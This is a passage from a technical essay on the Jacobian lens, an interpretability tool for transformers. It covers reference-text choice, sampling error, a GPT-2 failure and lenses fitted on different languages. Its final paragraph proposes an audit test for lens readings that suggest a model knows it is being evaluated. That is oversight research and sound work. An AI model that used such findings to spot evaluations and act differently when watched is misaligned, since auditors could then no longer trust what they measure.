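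A final test was to predict the persistence at which two variables swap ranks. One variable rotated and had a persistence of 0.95. The other didn't rotate, and its persistence was varied. For a rotation of 90 degrees, the formula predicts a swap at a persistence of about 0.65, so a variable that doesn't rotate can outrank a much more persistent one that does. The Bayes filter swapped where predicted. In 220 trained transformers, the swap point differed from the prediction by up to about 0.07, in opposite directions at the two layers. Some discrepancy is unsurprising, since the filter's Jacobian measures changes in probabilities and the transformer's measures changes in token scores.

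These experiments are good evidence that the theory describes trained networks when the hidden variables are independent and few. Applying it to Claude is more speculative. Ostrow and colleagues use lag coherence to explain why the J-lens finds a topic that Claude has been told to concentrate on while doing another task. They reason that the topic stays the same from token to token. But lag coherence measures whether a single push has the same effect on successive later tokens, and a concept can be active at every position without meeting this condition.

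### Coupling between transformer blocks

Without direct measurements of coherence, the closest evidence from large models concerns single blocks. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared the Jacobians of blocks at different tokens and layers in more than 30 language models. The identity path was removed first, so it can't account for any agreement.

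To compare J with another Jacobian J′, they take the first K output and input directions of J′, as the columns of U′ and V′, and compute

A = U′ᵀ J V′.

If the two matrices share their leading singular vectors in the same order, A is the diagonal matrix of J's K largest singular values. The coupling score is 1 minus the ratio of A's distance from that diagonal matrix to the sum of those singular values, so a perfect match scores 1.

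This score measures coherence better than a comparison of subspaces does. The arbitrary signs of singular vectors don't affect it, because the left and right vectors in each pair change sign together. But it does register a real reversal of the map. If J′ = −J and K = 1, then A is minus the leading singular value and the score is −1. The score is also low when the Jacobians disagree in the way that causes flattening. For the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), it is 0.1 with K = 1.

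Aubry and colleagues found clear coupling between the Jacobians that describe a token's effect on its own later state, across the tokens in a prompt and across layers, in trained models but none in untrained ones. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling between layers grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. The Jacobians that describe one token's effect on another matched closely for some pairs of tokens and poorly for others.

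These results partly fit the coherence account. If blocks respond to and write to the same directions at different tokens, their Jacobians reinforce one another when averaged. But the comparisons between tokens are within a single prompt, whereas context coherence also requires agreement between unrelated texts. The comparisons are also plotted as absolute values in A, which hide reversals of sign. And most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from effects on later tokens, where coupling is least reliable.

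Agreement between single blocks also doesn't determine what happens over many blocks. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. The overlap between each layer's leading 64 output directions and the next layer's leading 64 input directions was at or near the level for random subspaces.

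At first sight this contradicts the coupling results, but the two groups measured different things. Suppose two blocks both have the Jacobian uvᵀ without the identity path, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The blocks are perfectly coupled, since they read the same direction v and write the same direction u. Yet the second block doesn't respond to what the first one wrote. With the identity paths restored, the combined Jacobian is

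(I + uvᵀ)(I + uvᵀ) = I + 2uvᵀ,

so the two effects simply add. If both blocks instead had the Jacobian uuᵀ, a push along u would double at each block and quadruple over the two.

Aubry and colleagues assume the second kind of coupling when they explain why activations grow roughly exponentially with depth. Measurements by Fernando and Guitchounts make that assumption doubtful, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. They excluded the identity path and scored the overlap between each layer's own leading input and output directions on a scale where a symmetric matrix scores 1. The overlap stayed below about 0.2 in every layer.

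Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together. The product had only about seven effective directions in Llama, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, about six in Gemma and about 42 in OLMo. Training reduced OLMo's figure about eightfold, from about 326. A narrow map at each input could make averaging easier, because there are fewer directions to reconcile, but it could equally make it harder if each text has its own few directions. Golden's frozen maps suggest the second is a real risk, since they were nearly rank one for most phrases but had different singular vectors for each.

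## How the result depends on the reference text

A mean Jacobian depends on the network and on the inputs over which we average. Let p and q be the densities of two reference distributions, and let J̄_p and J̄_q be the mean Jacobians of the same network over them. Then

J̄_q − J̄_p = ∫ J(x)(q(x) − p(x)) dx.

The densities p and q both integrate to 1, so subtracting a fixed matrix C from J(x) doesn't change the difference between the mean Jacobians under p and q. Any part of the Jacobian that is the same at every input, such as the identity path, therefore cancels. If J(x) is always within r of C, the two means differ by at most r∫|q(x) − p(x)| dx.

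Suppose the inputs to the four-wedge function g all have x₂ near 0, with x₁ near 5 in a share s of them and near −5 in the rest. The gradient is (0, 1) when x₁ is near 5 and (0, −1) when x₁ is near −5, so the mean gradient is about (0, 2s − 1). It is (0, 0.8) for s = 0.9, zero for s = 0.5 and (0, −0.8) for s = 0.1. Although g is the same in all three cases, the mix of inputs determines the sign and size of the mean gradient. The second-moment matrix doesn't depend on s, but it changes if the inputs instead have x₂ near ±5 and x₁ near 0, because the gradient then points along x₁.

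For the J-lens, suppose a new reference text changes J̄ by a matrix whose largest singular value is e. By Weyl's inequality, which Ostrow and colleagues use in their theory, no singular value of J̄ changes by more than e. The singular vectors can still rotate by a large angle if two singular values are close. The J-lens direction for token c is J̄ᵀw_c, which changes by at most e‖w_c‖ however close the singular values are. Token directions are therefore more reliable than singular vectors when the reference text changes.

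Anyone who computes a J-lens chooses the texts, the source and target positions within them, and the weight of each Jacobian in the average. All three choices affect the result, but people often discuss only the texts.

### Positions and targets

A passage of S tokens has S(S + 1)/2 pairs of a source position and a target at the same or a later position. In S of these pairs, the source and target are the same position, so these pairs make up 2/(S + 1) of the average, or 12 per cent for passages of 16 tokens and 1.6 per cent for passages of 128. Since most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from later targets, cutting the same documents into shorter passages may give a worse lens. *JLence*, a reproduction of the method on four open models, uses this share to check its code at the final layer, where a state affects only itself and the average over all pairs must therefore be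 the identity matrix times 2/(S + 1).

Mistakes about positions and layers are easy to miss. The code for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of lenses for 24 stages of one model's training, matched a published lens only after four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers. One mistake is to record the input of a block instead of its output, which gives the Jacobian of the neighbouring layer. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, so the difference could be mistaken for noise. Another mistake is to include the last position of each text, whose only target is itself, so it adds a term close to the identity. The corrected code reproduced the published lens for Qwen3.5-4B with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

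### The weight of each Jacobian

In an average over two texts of 10 and 100 tokens, the longer text contributes half if each text counts equally, 91 per cent if each source position counts equally, and 99 per cent if each pair of positions counts equally. Cutting all texts to the same length, usually 128 tokens, makes their contributions equal under all three weightings.

Even with equal weights, large Jacobians can dominate small ones. Yan and colleagues define the energy of a pair of positions as the squared size of its Jacobian. They found that a small fraction of pairs holds most of the energy in a layer, and that this concentration increases with depth. In many of the strongest pairs, the source and target are the same position or close together. Others involve one of a few positions that influence many later ones or respond to many earlier ones.

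A few pairs can hold much of the energy and still have little effect on the mean. Suppose one Jacobian has size 10 and 99 others have size 1. The large one holds about half of the energy, 100 out of 199. If the small ones are all equal, their sum has size 99, and the large one changes the total little. But if they are perpendicular to one another as lists of entries, their sum has size √99, or about 10, so the large one contributes as much as all the others together. Energy is a good guide to influence on the mean when most Jacobians are nearly perpendicular to one another.

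Yan and colleagues tested whether the weak pairs only add noise. They computed lenses for Qwen3-8B from 200 WikiText examples and kept only the pairs with the most energy. Their score counts the combinations of layer and position at which an unspoken intermediate concept is among the lens's top ten tokens:

| Pairs kept | Questions with several steps | Multilingual questions | Average of six tasks |
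|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.58 | 40.07 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 50% | 15.58 | 38.53 | 18.60 |
| Strongest 20% | 16.35 | 48.40 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 10% | 15.78 | 47.38 | 22.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 13.26 | 31.56 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 13.28 | 33.61 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 16.75 | 30.44 | 15.02 |

Keeping the strongest 20 per cent raised the average score by 18 per cent. Scores rose on five of the six tasks, most of all on multilingual questions. They didn't rise on questions that need several steps of reasoning, which are the main reason for wanting to read unspoken concepts. On those questions the lens did best without any same-position pairs, which fits the idea that it finds such concepts through their effects on later tokens.

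One weakness of the score is that it also rises when a lens shows a concept in places where the model doesn't use it. All the lenses in the table come from the same 200 examples, so we can't tell whether the best share of pairs would differ for other texts.

### Reference texts in use

A J-lens takes a lot of computing, which is why many people use few texts. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, report about 11 GPU-hours for 100 texts with Qwen3.5-9B, and estimate 110 for 1,000. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages from text similar to a model's training data. Other lenses have quite different reference sets:

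- *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* uses 1,000 passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and skips the first 16 positions of each.
- *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the same model but only 24 texts, all of them chains of thought, in which a model reasons step by step.
- *jspace-lenses* uses 1,000 "diverse" prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and estimates the Jacobians from 32 random projections, which adds a further sampling error.
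- *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, uses 100 WikiText passages for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The computation took about 11 hours on a laptop.
- The Olmo collection uses 25 documents from the Pile, which mixes many kinds of text.

Qwen3-8B has at least three lenses, computed from encyclopedia articles (the WikiText lens by Yan and colleagues), web pages and chains of thought. Comparing them would be useful, although they also differ in the number of texts used and the positions skipped.

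*JLence* used Wikipedia as the reference text for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens for the 7-billion model ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10. The logit lens still ranked it below 50,000th in the middle layers. Swapping France for China changed the capital, language, continent and currency in the model's answers. But the swap also made the 9-billion Gemma model give Beijing as the capital of Germany.

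The selective effects of removing J-lens directions did not replicate. In the 9-billion-parameter model, removing 40 leading directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 36 per cent, but removing random directions lowered it by 32 per cent. *JLence* attributes this to the size of the model, but the reference text is another possible cause. To save memory, the recommended settings for this experiment average over 8 fragments of 16 tokens, and *JLence* notes that small reference sets leave the shallower layers noisy. A fair test of model size would need the same amount of reference text for every model.

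### The failure on GPT-2

The clearest negative result comes from a self-described beginner who computed J-lenses for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), then measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token at each layer on 60 new prompts. In the small model, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In the medium model, the logit lens did better at 22 layers, and the two were practically tied at the remaining one.

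The author also tested predictions of tokens one to five places ahead, because the J-lens is not meant for predicting the next token. In the small model, the J-lens's log-probabilities were 8 to 9 nats lower, so it gave the right tokens thousands of times less probability. In the medium model, the difference was 5.0 nats for the nearest token and rose to 7.3 for the farthest. This was smaller than in the small model at every distance, although the author took the rise as a sign that the problem gets worse with model size.

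The amount of text probably doesn't explain why the lenses did worse than the logit lens. The first lenses used 30 sequences, and increasing this to 150 changed almost nothing. The choice of positions mattered much more. Skipping the first 16 positions of each sequence reduced the mean of the median ranks in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping 32 reduced it to 408, but the logit lens still did better at every layer. A programming error is also unlikely, because the computed Jacobians matched the measured effects of small perturbations to within one part in a million.

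A second test on GPT-2 medium, using WikiText passages and skipping the first 16 positions, suggests that the method itself is partly responsible. The J-lens was again worse at predicting the next token. The strongest directions of J̄ amplified their inputs about ten times as much as the residual stream's identity path, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words over content. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J̄ improved the predictions at every layer. This is partly expected, since a large enough multiple turns the J-lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture outperformed the logit lens (0.294 against 0.275), so J̄ contained some useful information that the identity lacks. The difference is small and may rest on as few as 32 prompts.

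Model size probably matters too. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own, and found that the logit lens tied with or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens was ahead at layer 19, matching 11 per cent of the time against the logit lens's 3 per cent. The comparison also depends on the measure, since the J-lens ranked "Paris" between second and fourth at layers 7 to 13 of the smaller model, far higher than the logit lens did. GPT-2 is also an unusually good case for the logit lens. I therefore think the failure came mainly from the model and the weighting of directions, not from a shortage of reference text. However, neither test tried a different kind of text, so the choice of corpus may still contribute.

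### Lenses from different languages

He and colleagues made the most direct comparison of reference texts. They computed separate J-lenses from English, Chinese and German web pages and applied them to exactly the same activations. Any difference in the readings must therefore come from the lenses. For Ministral-3-8B, they also computed two lenses per language from separate sets of 100 texts. The table gives the percentage of 80 prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens:

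| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100 | 85 | 70 | 65 |
| Two English lenses | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Fitting the lens on a new sample in the same language hardly changes its top token, but fitting it on another language changes the token on most prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 51 to 80 per cent of prompts at the four tested layers. With 300 texts per language instead of 100, the range was 54 to 79 per cent. English and German lenses differed on up to 87 per cent of prompts, even after He and colleagues excluded words that are similar in both languages. Lenses that they fitted by regression differed on up to 94 per cent, so the problem is not specific to Jacobians.

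In many of these disagreements, the lenses give different words for the same concept. When a Chinese prompt asks for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gives "London" and the Chinese lens gives the Chinese name for London. To compare concepts rather than words, He and colleagues decomposed the rows of the unembedding into features that several tokens can share. When the top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both scores in 44 per cent of cases in Qwen and about 60 per cent in Ministral. Over all features, the contributions had a cosine similarity of about 0.70 between languages, compared with at least 0.98 for two lenses in the same language and below 0.10 for unrelated concepts.

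A plausible explanation is that the same input direction has different output directions depending on the language of the text. A push towards the concept of London makes the English word more likely in English text and the Chinese word more likely in Chinese text. If the reference text combines both languages, the result still depends on the mix. When a fraction a of the text is English and the rest is Chinese, the mean Jacobian is aJ̄_English + (1 − a)J̄_Chinese, and a determines which word ranks higher.

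The language of a reading is weak evidence about which language a model "thinks" in, because it can depend on the language of the reference text. On 39 of the 80 prompts in Qwen, the readings over the tested layers were mostly in Latin script with the English lens and mostly in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. This weakens the inference by Gurnee and colleagues, who took English readings on a Chinese prompt as evidence that the intermediate computation happens in English. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* partly guards against this problem by counting both English and Chinese words for falsity among the lens's top tokens.

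### Sampling error and dependence on the corpus

A lens computed from a finite sample of texts differs from the mean Jacobian of its reference distribution. Let V be the average squared distance between one text's contribution and that mean. For n independent texts, the expected squared error of the lens is V/n, so the typical error falls as 1/√n. Here n is the number of texts rather than positions, because positions in the same text are not independent.

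Now compare lenses from two corpora p and q, with n_p and n_q texts. The expected squared distance between them is

‖J̄_p − J̄_q‖² + V_p/n_p + V_q/n_q.

More texts reduce the last two terms but leave the first unchanged. In the example of g, suppose the share s of inputs with x₁ near 5 is 0.6 in one corpus and 0.4 in another. The second entry of the mean gradient is then 0.2 in the first corpus and −0.2 in the second. A sample of 100 inputs gives a typical error of about 0.1, and 10,000 inputs reduce this to 0.01. The larger samples only make it more certain that the two corpora give opposite signs.

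To estimate the sampling error of a lens computed from n texts, we can divide the texts at random into two equal groups and compute a lens from each. The expected squared distance between these two lenses is 4V/n, so half the typical distance between them estimates the error of the lens from all n texts. Estimating V this way for each corpus lets us subtract the sampling terms from the squared distance between the corpora's lenses.

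The sampling error also depends on the layer, so a single figure for how many texts a lens needs is too simple. In the second GPT-2 test, the error fell as 1/√n, as expected, but was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Layer 4 would therefore need about 16 times as many texts for the same accuracy. *olmo-3-7b-jlens* warns that shallow layers can remain unreliable even with 1,000 prompts.

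The identity path can make two lenses look more alike than they are. The Olmo collection compares J̄ᵀv for 32 fixed random vectors v at one layer. A randomly initialised model and the fully trained one had a cosine similarity of 0.51, because both results contain v. After subtracting v from each, the similarity fell to 0.008. Lenses computed from two separate samples of 25 texts at the same stage of training had a similarity of 0.987, and lenses from stages 1,814 steps apart near the end of training had a similarity of 0.974. Smaller changes between stages are too close to the sampling error to interpret.

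To compare subspaces, one can use the overlap score that Saini and colleagues applied to their image encoder, the average of cos²θᵢ over the principal angles θᵢ. The overlap between their split halves and the full fit was about 0.95, which corresponds to a typical angle of 13 degrees. The overlap was 0.51 after a change of target, which corresponds to 44 degrees. Cutting the number of random vectors per crop from eight to two still left an overlap of 0.967. Saini and colleagues recommend storing the list of reference images and the random seed with every lens.

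No one seems to have published principal angles between J-lenses computed from different corpora for language models. Ostrow and colleagues sampled suitable Jacobians from 16 datasets, but they averaged all the datasets together. Six texts per dataset would be few for a full comparison, but might be enough to detect large differences, such as those between languages.

Directions estimated from two halves of a narrow corpus can agree closely and still fail on other kinds of text. One can test for this by moving activations along the direction in new texts and comparing the change in the token's score with the predicted change. The new texts should include kinds absent from the reference set, with results reported separately for each kind. For g, the direction (0, 1) from a sample with s = 0.9 would raise the output by the full step near x₁ = 5 and lower it by the full step near x₁ = −5. The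 direction would still appear to work on average over a test set with the same mix.

He and colleagues compare only readings, so we don't know whether their English and Chinese lenses would also differ in how well their directions steer the model. They propose a related test for safety audits, which sometimes use lenses to look for signs that a model knows it is under evaluation. An auditor would compute several lenses from texts that differ in how often they mention oversight, then apply them to the same activations. If the apparent signs of awareness changed with the lens, they would partly reflect the reference text. A separate experiment would vary the cues about oversight in the prompt and check whether the readings change with the model's choices.
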